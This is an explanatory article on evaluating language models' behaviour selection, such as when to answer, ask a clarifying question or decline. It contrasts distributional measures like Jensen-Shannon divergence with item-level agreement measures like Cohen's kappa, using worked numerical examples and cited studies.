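# Measuring whether a model selects the right behaviour for each situation: item-level agreement and distributional match

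## What it means to choose the right behaviour for a situation

At each turn of a conversation, a language model chooses a kind of response, such as answering, asking what the user meant, refusing, or offering comfort. Researchers often want to know whether a model makes this choice as people do. They can compare how often the model and people give each kind of response, and they can check whether both give the same kind at the same point in each conversation. A model can match people's overall counts exactly and still choose differently in individual conversations. For example, a helpline worker who asks a question in three randomly chosen calls out of ten has the same totals as a colleague who asks only in the three calls where the caller was unclear.

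*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares people with language models on the small acts, such as clarifying questions, that speakers use to make sure they understand one another. It reports both how often each act occurs and Cohen's kappa, a measure of case-by-case agreement that corrects for chance, because an act in a model's reply may not fall "in the same place as in human dialogue". The paper gives the example of an agent that performs such an act at every turn, which would avoid presuming too much but would irritate people.

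*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) illustrates how badly totals can mislead. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on shopping dialogues in which a user refers to an object in a scene ("What size is that jacket?") and sometimes one object fits, sometimes several. The model had no training for the task and was told only to act as a shopping assistant. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Since the test set holds 1,701 unambiguous cases and 782 ambiguous ones, the model asked in about 44% of all cases, while about 31% called for a question. It asked too rarely where a question would help, yet those two totals alone would suggest that it should simply ask somewhat less. On a score that rewards finding the right object and subtracts a small penalty for each question, it did worse (0.486) than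 a policy of never asking (0.584).

### Situations, labels and the table that crosses them

A *situation*, which statisticians would call an "item", is one case in which someone must choose a behaviour. It is usually a conversation up to the next turn. A *behaviour label* is the category a reader assigns to what a person or model did in that situation, such as "asks a clarifying question".

How often a model appears to use a behaviour can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the label. Most of the questions that Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model asked were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else, and only a handful asked which object the user meant. The model therefore asks often if the label is "asks a question", but rarely if it is "asks a clarifying question". Shaikh and colleagues also separate clarifying questions from follow-up questions, which take the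 previous remark as understood and invite the speaker to say more. They mention a test for telling the two apart, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. When a message contained several such acts, their annotators labelled only the most relevant one.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) makes a finer distinction, between asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") and asking for a missing fact (such as which of two files with the same name the user means). Its 156 short scenarios involve AI agents that can send emails, delete files or buy things. Failures at the two kinds of asking need different fixes, and a single label "asks" would hide which fix an agent needs.

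The *overall mix*, which statisticians call the marginal distribution, is the share of each label across all situations. The *per-situation distribution* is the share of each label within a single situation. If fifty people receive the same message, perhaps 35 answer it and 15 ask what the sender meant, a split of 70 to 30. Fifty replies from a model to that message give the model's split. The overall mix does not determine these splits. If half of all human responses are questions, every message might divide people evenly, or half the messages might make everyone ask and the other half make nobody ask. *Distributional match*, the closeness of two distributions of behaviour, can refer to the overall mix or to the per-situation distributions, so a claim that a model "matches the human distribution" is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

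To see where behaviours occur, researchers tabulate the human labels against the model's. Each row is something people did, each column is something the model did, and each cell counts the situations with that combination. Meteorologists have long used the same kind of table. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that weather scientists maintain, includes a made-up year in which forecasters predict rain on 120 days and it rains on 105. The ratio of those totals is 1.14, which looks like slight overforecasting, but according to the site this ratio "only measures relative frequencies". It rained on 82 of the predicted days and stayed dry on 38, and rain was not forecast on the other 23 wet days. The inner cells are the joint distribution, and the totals are called the marginal distribution because they appear in the table's margins.

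### One hundred messages and two models

Suppose users send 100 messages, and we record how a person responds to each one. People answer 60, ask a clarifying question about 30 and decline 10.

Model A has the same totals but chooses without regard to the message. It answers 60% of the messages that people answered, and also 60% of those where they asked and 60% of those they declined. (A real random chooser would land near these counts and not exactly on them; the table holds the averages.)

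| | Model A answers | Model A asks | Model A declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answered | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| People asked | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| People declined | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Model B answers every message that people answered, but it also answers five where people asked a question and five that they declined.

| | Model B answers | Model B asks | Model B declines | Total |
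|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answered | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| People asked | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| People declined | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 |

The bottom row of each table shows the model's overall mix. Model A's is 60, 30 and 10, identical to the human mix, while Model B's is 70, 25 and 5. Any measure that uses only these totals, such as Jensen-Shannon distance applied to the overall mix, must rank Model A ahead of Model B, regardless of the other cells in the table.

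The cells on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, count the messages where the model and people did the same thing. They add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 for Model A and 60 + 25 + 5 = 90 for Model B, so Model B is far better at selection. Model A still matches people 46 times even though it ignores its input. Most of these matches are in the top left cell, because people and Model A both answer often and so, by chance, both answer the same 36 messages.

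Model A's totals come out right because its errors cancel. For example, it fails to ask a clarifying question in 21 messages where people asked one, and asks in 21 where they did not, so its total is still the correct 30. Model B fails to ask in 5 and never asks where people did not, so its total is 5 too low. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018), a paper on estimating how common each category is, explains that the quality of the individual labels depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the quality of the estimated share depends on the difference between them. For Model A the sum is 42 and the difference is 0, and for Model B both are 5. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives another example, in which a classifier makes mistakes in both directions and still produces the correct number of positive cases, 1,000.

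The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Pochampally counts separately how often an agent goes ahead where people would have held back, and how often it holds back where people would have gone ahead. If asking and declining both count as holding back, Model A goes ahead in 24 of the 40 messages where people held back, and holds back in 24 of the 60 that they answered. Model B goes ahead in 10 of the 40 and never holds back where people answered. Its mistakes are all in the same direction, so they show up in its totals. These mistakes may also be serious. Model B answers five of the ten messages that people declined, and if those five were requests for help with something dangerous, agreement in 90 cases out of 100 would not be very reassuring.

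### Who needs selection and who needs totals

The designer of an assistant needs it to choose behaviour that suits each situation. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A fuller version of the rule, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, has the assistant weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. A wrong guess may lead to a mediocre reply, or it may send a text meant for someone's spouse to an ex. Unless the stakes are high or the request is too unclear to attempt, the assistant should usually try to answer and mention what further information would help. The correct percentage of clarifying questions therefore depends on which messages the assistant receives.

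A model can serve users better by asking fewer, well-chosen questions than by asking more. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that estimates, for each request, whether a question would improve the eventual action enough to justify bothering the user. The method reached preference-satisfaction rates of 56 to 59%, against 44% for a policy specially trained in clarification, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking. Some of the gain may come from better questions as well as better timing, but the number of questions was a poor guide to how well users fared.

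Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, point out that social scientists who sort blogs or speeches by computer usually want the proportion in each category and care little about any single document. A method that labels most individual items correctly can still mislead them about those proportions. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, give the example of the rule "war never occurs", which is correct for over 99% of pairs of countries in a given year but useless for studying how common war is. They also note that the share of mail in a spam folder is a biased estimate of how much spam arrives, because people mind losing a real message more than seeing some junk, and engineers tune the filters accordingly. Model B has a similar bias. A pollster who used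 it to estimate how often people decline would report 5%, half the true figure, while Model A would give the correct one.

That holds only when the question is about the whole population. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, study "digital twins", models that imitate particular survey respondents, and they accept matching distributions as a useful goal when the target is a population summary. They also note that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents leaves the distribution unchanged but destroys all information about who answered what. Model A is that shuffle applied to messages. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise limits its conclusion to groups. The models in that study reproduced several regularities in how groups of people revise their beliefs, but the discussion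 says they may still diverge substantially from individual people, which the experiment did not test.

### Why human labels serve as the reference

So far the human label has been treated as the right choice, but some tasks do not need one. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test, the scene annotations settle whether one object or several fit the request, so a program can work out whether a question is necessary. No such annotations settle whether to comfort, decline or ask in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, with the many situations that have "no one morally correct answer" and where what counts as helpful depends heavily on context. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to studying the records that AI systems leave behind, makes a similar distinction.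 A program can check whether output has a valid format, but judging harmfulness or tone takes several human raters. Automated judges cannot simply replace the raters because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out, disagreement between judges does not reveal which of them is right. Its annotators therefore worked without seeing any automated verdict.

Human labels record what people chose, including their mistakes. Pochampally, whose labels come from three computer-science students, treats them as "an informed reference point" rather than ground truth. Meteorologists have a similar problem because rain gauges also make errors. According to *Forecast verification*, they mostly ignore these errors, which is reasonable when the errors are much smaller than those they expect in the forecast. Human labels often fail to meet that condition, because two sensible people may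 well respond differently to the same message.

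## Comparing the overall mix of behaviours

The simplest comparison between a model and people uses only the overall share of each behaviour. Several formulas reduce the difference between the two mixes to a single number. In these formulas, P is the set of human shares (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the example of the 100 messages), Q is the set of model shares (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for Model B), and pᵢ and qᵢ are the human and model shares of behaviour i.

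*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For Model B this gives ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The half is needed because the sum counts every difference twice, since a larger share for one behaviour means a smaller share for others. A total variation of 0.10 means that ten of Model B's hundred labels would have to change to match the human mix. Total variation is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no behaviour in common.

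### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

Total variation treats a fall from 10% to 5% exactly like a fall from 60% to 55%, although the first halves a behaviour and the second barely dents it. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios instead:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D(P‖Q) comes from data compression. An efficient code gives common labels short codewords, and D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per label needed to send human labels with a code designed for the model's mix. For Model B, it is 0.045 bits. Sending the model's labels with a code designed for the human mix takes 0.040 extra bits per label, so the value depends on the order of the two distributions.

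A worse problem arises when the model never uses some behaviour. If Model B never declined, the formula would divide 0.10 by zero and the divergence would be infinite, however well the other behaviours matched. In a small sample, a rare behaviour can easily be absent by chance.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which Jianhua Lin introduced in 1991, solves both problems by comparing each side with the midpoint M, whose shares are mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

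JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Any behaviour that either side uses has a share above zero in M, so the calculation never divides by zero. Each mᵢ is at least half of pᵢ and at least half of qᵢ, so the ratios pᵢ/mᵢ and qᵢ/mᵢ never exceed 2. Their base-2 logarithms therefore never exceed 1, and the divergence stays between 0 and 1. Because the two halves are averaged, swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) reports that Gallager had already considered a more general version in 1968.

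Model B's midpoint with people is (0.65, 0.275, 0.075). The two halves come to 0.0099 and 0.0112 bits, and their average is about 0.0105. One way to picture this number is a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether a player sees one label drawn from the human mix or one from the model's, and the player must work out which. The divergence is the average information that the label gives about the coin, where one full bit would settle the matter. A label from this game gives about a hundredth of a bit. (Total variation also has a meaning here: the best possible guesser is right 55% of the time, half of 0.10 above an even chance.)

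The divergence can still violate the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. A model that always answers and a model that always asks are 1 bit apart, but each is only 0.311 bits from a model that does each half the time, so the detour totals 0.623 bits. Taking square roots fixes this, making the two legs 0.558 each and the detour 1.116, while the direct distance stays at 1. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric closely related to the divergence, and Briët and Harremoës credit them with the proof that Jensen-Shannon divergence is the square of a metric. The square root is called the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, and for Model B it is 0.103.

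Because of this property, if a model is 0.10 from one group of people, and that group is 0.05 from another, the model can be at most 0.15 from the second group. We couldn't infer this limit in the same way if we used a divergence instead.

### One pair of mixes, six numbers

Reports often say "Jensen-Shannon" without specifying whether they mean the divergence or the distance, or which logarithm they used. For Model B these choices give the following values:

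| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.0105 | 0.0073 | 0.0032 |
| Distance | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.056 |

The largest number is more than thirty times the smallest, even though the model is the same. Software packages also differ in what they calculate. The Python library SciPy returns the distance and uses natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. The R function described in Quantargo's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* uses base 2 by default, while another R function, *jsd*, defaults to the natural logarithm. A GitHub user pointed out that the "distance" in one R package was actually the divergence, after noticing that SciPy returned the square root of that value. A reader who finds 0.01 in one paper and 0.10 in another needs to know which measure and logarithm base each used before concluding that the first model is ten times closer to people.

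### Why shuffling changes nothing

Model A, which ignores the message, scores 0 on every measure so far, because each difference is 0, each ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Wang and colleagues' observation about shuffled survey answers holds for every model and every measure that takes only P and Q as input. The share qᵢ is the number of situations in which the model produced behaviour i, divided by the number of situations. Shuffling the model's labels moves them between situations without adding or removing any, so the count for each behaviour, and therefore each qᵢ, stays the same. Any measure calculated only from P and Q is then unchanged too.

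Applied to Model B, the shuffle cuts the number of messages on which it does what people did from 90 to about 50, on average. Its total variation is still 0.10 and its divergence still 0.0105. No refinement of the formula can help, because the information about which label went with which message is gone before the formula begins. (The same formulas can also compare many responses to a single message, which is a different use.)

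### What the totals do reveal

A large distance between the mixes still shows that the model chooses differently from people in at least some situations. The table adds two imaginary models to the earlier pair, one that never declines and one that has collapsed onto a single behaviour.

| | Answers / asks / declines | Total variation | Divergence (bits) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
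| Model B | 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.10 | 0.0105 | 0.103 |
| Never declines | 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.230 |
| Always answers | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.236 | 0.486 |

Total variation is the same for Model B and the model that never declines, because ten labels would have to change in either case. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is five times as large for the model that never declines, because one behaviour is missing entirely. The model that always answers matches what people did in 60 of 100 messages, compared with 46 for Model A. Someone who looked only at that count would prefer the model that always answers and miss that it never uses two of the three behaviours.

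Even strong models can agree well with human labels on individual items and still get the overall mix wrong on real data. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, used language models to sort statements about migrants into kinds of solidarity and anti-solidarity. The best models, especially GPT-5, agreed with human labels about as well as human annotators agreed with one another. But the models' raw totals overcounted solidarity based on belonging to the same group, while compassion was the dominant form in the human labels. The models' errors tended in the same direction, so they added up in the totals. A statistical correction based on a smaller set of human labels brought the trends closer to the human ones.

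A distance has no sign, so a score of 0.10 does not show whether a model asks too much or too little. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) adds that a divergence alone does not show whether a change is desirable. Reports should therefore give the underlying shares next to the score. Splitting the divergence by behaviour also helps. Declining accounts for 0.0061 of Model B's 0.0105 bits, more than answering and asking together, although the largest absolute difference is in answering.

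### How much distance chance produces

Two samples from the same population almost never have exactly the same mix. Because none of these measures can go below zero, sampling errors raise the average score instead of cancelling out across repetitions.

The size of this inflation is easy to estimate. When two mixes are close, the divergence in bits is approximately

JSD ≈ (1 / (8 ln 2)) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / mᵢ

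which is a form of the chi-square statistic. (Endres and Schindelin likewise note that the square root of the chi-square distance approximates their metric.) If two separate samples of n independent responses come from one population with k behaviours, the sum averages about 2(k − 1) / n. The expected divergence is therefore about (k − 1) / (4n ln 2). With three behaviours and 100 responses on each side, that is 0.007 bits, two-thirds of Model B's score, between two groups with identical habits. With 1,000 responses on each side it falls to 0.0007.

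Model B's score is better evidence than this comparison suggests, because the model and the people responded to the same messages, and all ten mistakes would rarely go in the same direction by luck. However, readers can't see this from the totals alone.

Behaviours in real conversations are not independent draws, so researchers can measure the noise directly by comparing one set of human conversations with another. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) did this for German e-mail counselling. Privacy rules out publishing the real conversations, so the team assembled 86 substitute conversations, some written by experienced counsellors and others exchanged between counsellors and trained role-players. They wanted to know whether counsellors in the substitutes used the same mix of nine strategies, such as clarifying the problem or offering solutions, as counsellors in 124 real conversations.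 A classifier labelled every passage in both sets.

To find the *noise floor*, they split the real conversations at random into two halves, calculated the divergence between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They split whole conversations rather than single passages because passages from one conversation tend to resemble one another. The average divergence between halves was 0.0016 bits. The divergence between the substitute and the real conversations was 0.0035 bits, larger than in 96% of the random splits.

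This check was still somewhat too lenient, because comparing two halves of 62 conversations each is noisier than comparing 86 conversations with 124. The team therefore also drew random samples of those sizes from the real conversations. The average divergence between these samples was 0.0009, and 95% of the values fell below 0.0020. The observed gap is clearly more than noise, although the paper sometimes describes the counsellors' side as within the noise band. More labels also raise the noise floor, which was 0.0051 with 38 finer counsellor categories. A divergence of 0.004 could therefore be a real difference with nine labels but only noise with 38.

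With enough conversations, even a very small difference will exceed the floor, so exceeding it does not make a difference important. Steigerwald and colleagues therefore added an upper reference point, the divergence between the real conversations and each of two English collections of counselling dialogue. These divergences were 0.27 and 0.31, compared with 0.020 for the substitute. The substitute's figure is higher here than 0.0035 because this comparison divided messages into coarser passages. The researchers describe the substitute's gap as an order of magnitude smaller, which is correct for divergences. As distances, the figures are about 0.52 and 0.55 compared with 0.14, a ratio of less than four, which sounds less impressive.

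They also divided each conversation into five stages and compared the mix at each stage, to find differences that cancel out over a whole conversation. The role-played conversations had a divergence of 0.0066 overall but 0.039 in the final fifth, where their counsellors were still analysing the problem while real conversations were winding down. The divergence in each of the last two stages was outside the noise band for that stage. This method catches some mismatches that the overall comparison misses, but it still can't detect labels shuffled within a stage, because shuffling them leaves the mix unchanged.

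### Rare behaviours

Steigerwald and colleagues warn that common categories dominate the divergence, so a rare one can differ sharply with little effect on the score. This is because a behaviour can add at most its midpoint share, mᵢ, in bits. If people refer someone to emergency services in 1% of situations and a model never does, the omission adds only 0.005 bits, half of Model B's total, even though on a helpline it could be the most important fact about the model.

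*Pearson's chi-square divergence* is much more sensitive to overuse of rare behaviours:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Chi-square divergence divides by the human share alone. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the human and model shares with their midpoint, which rises with the model's share and so limits the penalty. Suppose that out of 100 messages, people answer 60, ask about 39 and decline one, while a model answers 58, asks about 37 and declines five. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0108, almost the same as Model B's. The chi-square divergence is 0.16, against 0.05 for Model B, because this model declines five times as often as people do.

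The two measures gave different results in a study of simulated security experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to reproduce the answers that 20 practitioners had given in an earlier survey about security alarms. Each model simulated a group of 20 practitioners ten times. The models looked close to the practitioners on Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far off on chi-square, and their ranking changed markedly. The researchers attribute this to the models reproducing the general shape of the human answers while giving too much weight to options that few practitioners chose.

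The change in ranking is stronger evidence than the high and low scores, because the study converted the two measures to similarity scores in different ways (1 − JSD and 1 / (1 + χ²)). Random variation in the models' answers probably doesn't explain the change, since each model gave nearly identical distributions in all ten runs. Random variation in the human answers is harder to rule out, because each of the 20 respondents accounts for five percentage points. If a model gives 20% to an option that one practitioner chose, that option adds 0.45 to the chi-square divergence. If two practitioners chose it, it adds only 0.10, and if nobody did, the formula divides by zero. Chi-square is good at detecting overuse of rare behaviours, but it requires enough human responses to establish how rare they are.

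Jensen-Shannon divergence does not always give a favourable result. When Giarimpampa and colleagues compared models with yearly surveys of security staff from 2017 to 2025, similarity was also low on this measure for every model and every year.

Another option is to score the common and rare behaviours separately, so that large differences among the rare ones show up in their own score. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. They calculated the divergence for all the airports together, then separately for the five most likely and for the rest, rescaling the shares in each group to add up to 1. The smallest Llama model gave some probability to 29 destinations in its first response, but to 100 over twenty responses. A behaviour missing from a small sample may therefore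 appear in a larger one.

### Labels with an order

All the measures above treat any two different behaviours as equally different. That suits answering, asking and declining, which have no obvious order, but some labels form a scale, such as a tutor's options of saying nothing about a mistake, giving a hint or correcting it outright. In a rainfall example from University of Utah lecture notes, total variation ignores that 1.0012 inches is very similar to 1.0014.

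*Wasserstein distance* takes the order of the behaviours into account. It measures the least work needed to turn one mix into the other, where work is the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose human tutors say nothing in 60% of cases, hint in 30% and correct in 10%. Two models each say nothing in only 50% of cases. The first gives hints in the extra 10%, and the second gives corrections. Both have a total variation of 0.10 from the tutors. If each step on the scale counts as 1, their Wasserstein distances are 0.10 and 0.20, because hinting is one step from silence and correcting is two. The researcher has to choose the size of the steps, and equal steps will understate the difference if correcting a pupil is a much bigger intervention than hinting. Like the other measures, Wasserstein distance stays the same if a model's behaviours are shuffled among situations, so it cannot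 detect a model that matches the tutors' mix but gives every hint to a pupil who had made no mistake.

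## Comparing the choices one situation at a time

The most direct check on a model's choices is *observed agreement*, the share of situations in which the model's label matches the human label. In the example of the 100 messages, it is 0.46 for Model A and 0.90 for Model B.

Its weakness is that a model can score well while ignoring the messages. The model that always answers gets 0.60. If people had answered 95 of the 100 messages, it would have scored 0.95, and a model that used the content of the messages but asked a few badly placed questions might have scored lower. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, recalls a researcher who had "water" labelled as a noun every time because it usually is one. This rule improves the score but mislabels "water" whenever it is a verb, as in "water the plants".

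### Deriving Cohen's kappa

In 1960, Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for comparing two human raters who sort the same cases into categories. It subtracts the agreement the raters would reach if each still picked each category as often as before, but chose independently of the case.

Take Model B. People answer 60% of messages and the model answers 70%. If neither choice depended on the message, both would answer 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the time. Both would ask in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and both would decline in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. These add up to 0.50, the *chance agreement*. It is also the average agreement left after shuffling Model B's labels. In symbols, with the same shares pᵢ and qᵢ as before:

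Pₑ = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Model B's observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.90, which is 0.40 more than chance. The most it could have gained over chance is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. *Cohen's kappa* is the first number divided by the second:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

A kappa of 0.80 means that the model's agreement with people is 80% of the way from what shuffled labels would produce to perfect agreement, not that the model was right 80% of the time. Model B disagrees with people on 10 messages, where shuffled labels would disagree on 50, so it avoids four-fifths of those disagreements.

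Model A's chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, equal to its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. The model that always answers has an observed agreement of 0.60 and a chance agreement of 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, so its kappa is also 0. A negative kappa means the two sides agree less often than they would if they chose independently.

### One behaviour against the rest

A single kappa may not reveal a complete failure on a rare behaviour. The model from the previous section never declines. If it answers all ten messages people declined but matches people on the other 90, its chance agreement is 0.42 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.51, so its kappa is 0.39 / 0.49, which rounds to 0.80. Model B, which declines half of the messages it should, has the same kappa.

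A researcher can find the failure by calculating kappa for a single behaviour, with all the other labels merged into one. For declining, Model B and people both decline the same 5 messages and both do something else with 90, so observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.14 = 0.64.

| Kappa for | Model B | Never declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answering against the rest | 0.78 | 0.78 |
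| Asking against the rest | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Declining against the rest | 0.64 | 0 |
| All three behaviours | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for single behaviours, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, defends it as a summary for this reason, but also warns that a single number loses a lot of information. Each behaviour is weighted by its own value of 1 − Pₑ, which is small when the behaviour is rare. For Model B, declining has 14% of the weight and answering has 46%.

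Warrens illustrates this with 223 psychotic patients, each diagnosed by both their clinic and a pair of research psychiatrists. Kappa was 0.432 overall, but for individual diagnoses it ranged from 0.534 for bipolar disorder to 0.312 for the leftover category "other". A reader would need the separate values to judge how far to trust a particular diagnosis.

### When one behaviour dominates

Two pairs of raters who agree equally often can have very different kappas. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* starts with a balanced case. Suppose a person and a model agree on 90 of 100 messages: both answer 45, both ask about 45, and the ten disagreements split evenly. Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If both instead answer 85 and both ask about 5, with the ten disagreements still split evenly, each answers 90 messages in total. Chance agreement then rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls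 to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

*The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) gives an extreme example, with 90 agreements on the common label and none on the rare one. Kappa is then −0.05, even though the two sides agree 90% of the time. Mild imbalance lowers kappa much less, to 0.76 with 65 agreements on one label and 25 on the other.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox, in 1990. It matters for language models because many behaviours of interest are rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which measures whether automated judges give the same safety verdicts, reports raw agreement next to kappa because in some of its settings nearly every verdict on whether a model refused was "no".

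If one side gives the same label every time, observed and chance agreement are equal and kappa is 0, as it was for the model that always answers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which looks for AI harms in social media commentary, reports kappas of 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator always chose the most common label. If both sides give only that label, the formula divides zero by zero, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) rightly reports kappa as undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. The formula can't produce that result, because complete agreement gives a kappa of 1 if more than one label occurs and no value if only one does. The zero probably comes from software that fills in a 0 when there is no value.

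### When the two mixes differ

Kappa also depends on how closely the two mixes match. Suppose a person and a model agree on 80 of 100 messages. If each answers 70 messages and asks a question in response to the other 30, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.52. If a second model also agrees with the person on 80 messages but answers only 50, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. The second model gets a higher kappa for the same number of matches, although it asks questions far too often.

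Di Eugenio and Glass found the same pattern in a dialogue task, in which coders decide whether a speaker's "okay" accepts a proposal or only acknowledges it. In both of their examples, the coders agree on 65 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.29 when one coder marks 55 cases as acceptances and the other marks 60, but 0.36 when the totals are 75 and 40. (The paper prints 0.27 and 0.418, which do not follow from its tables.) *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010), also by Warrens, proves the general result that, at a fixed level of observed agreement, judges with similar mixes of labels get a lower kappa than judges with different mixes.

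At equal agreement, kappa is lower for a model that overuses the most common behaviour than for one that underuses it, because chance agreement is higher when a model concentrates on the behaviours that people use most. If the person answers 70 messages, the model answers 90, and they agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.66 and kappa is only 0.41. The model that answered 50 had a kappa of 0.60, although its mix was equally far from the person's. Model B overuses answering, so its kappa is 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 that a model with 90 matches and the exact human mix would score.

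So kappa does not isolate selection from the overall mix. When two models have different kappas, the gap can come from better placement of behaviours, from different totals, or from both. (The mixes also limit the highest kappa a model can reach.)

### The dispute over kappa

Critics regard the prevalence effect as a mistake in how kappa estimates chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters decide whether 125 people have some trait. Both see it in 118 people, only the first rater sees it in five others, and only the second sees it in the remaining two. They agree 94% of the time, yet a close relative of kappa is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and expects such raters to be highly reliable.

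However, the two raters marked the trait absent seven times between them, and never for the same person. If the rare label were "refer this caller to emergency services", the raters would have picked out seven callers without agreeing on one, and a score near zero would describe that quite well. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a similar defence by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is very hard to achieve for any measure in a very homogeneous population. When nearly all the cases are alike, there is little evidence that the raters can tell them apart.

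A model's users may notice the same effect. Suppose a model asks a question about 80% of unclear messages and 10% of clear ones. If 500 of 1,000 messages are unclear, it asks 450 questions, of which 400 are needed. If only 50 are unclear, it asks 135 questions, of which 40 are needed. The model responds to each kind of message as before, and its observed agreement rises from 0.85 to 0.895, but its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.39. Users would probably understand the drop, because 70% of the model's questions are now unnecessary.

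Epidemiologists have made a related case for kappa. Errors in classifying people make links, such as one between an exposure and a disease, look weaker than they are. The 1988 paper *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that kappa can sometimes indicate how free a measured link is of this distortion, even though kappa depends strongly on how common the trait is.

Powers instead objects that kappa treats both sides the same way, which suits two human raters but not a model and the reference it should reproduce. Powers prefers *informedness*, which for two labels is the rate at which the model chooses a behaviour when it should, minus the rate at which it chooses it when it should not. For the imaginary model above, this is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, however many of the messages are unclear.

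Powers tests the measures on a system that knows the right label in 15% of cases and guesses in the rest. When 80% of the cases are positive but only 20% of the guesses are, informedness is still 0.15. Cohen's kappa drops to 0.08, and a version of kappa that pools the two percentages drops to −0.17. Powers concludes that none of the symmetric kappas "designed for raters are suitable for classifiers".

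That verdict is too sweeping, because the two measures suit different purposes. Informedness is better for testing whether a model can recognise unclear messages, because it does not change with the mix of messages in the test. But a model can also score 0.70 on informedness when most of the questions it asks are unnecessary, so the score is a poor guide to what users will experience. Kappa is a better guide to that, but only if the test messages resemble the real ones.

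### Other definitions of chance

Most of the rival coefficients keep Cohen's formula and replace only Pₑ, the chance-agreement term. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that nobody observes chance agreement. It is always estimated from a model of how labels would be assigned without any real agreement, and each coefficient uses a different model.

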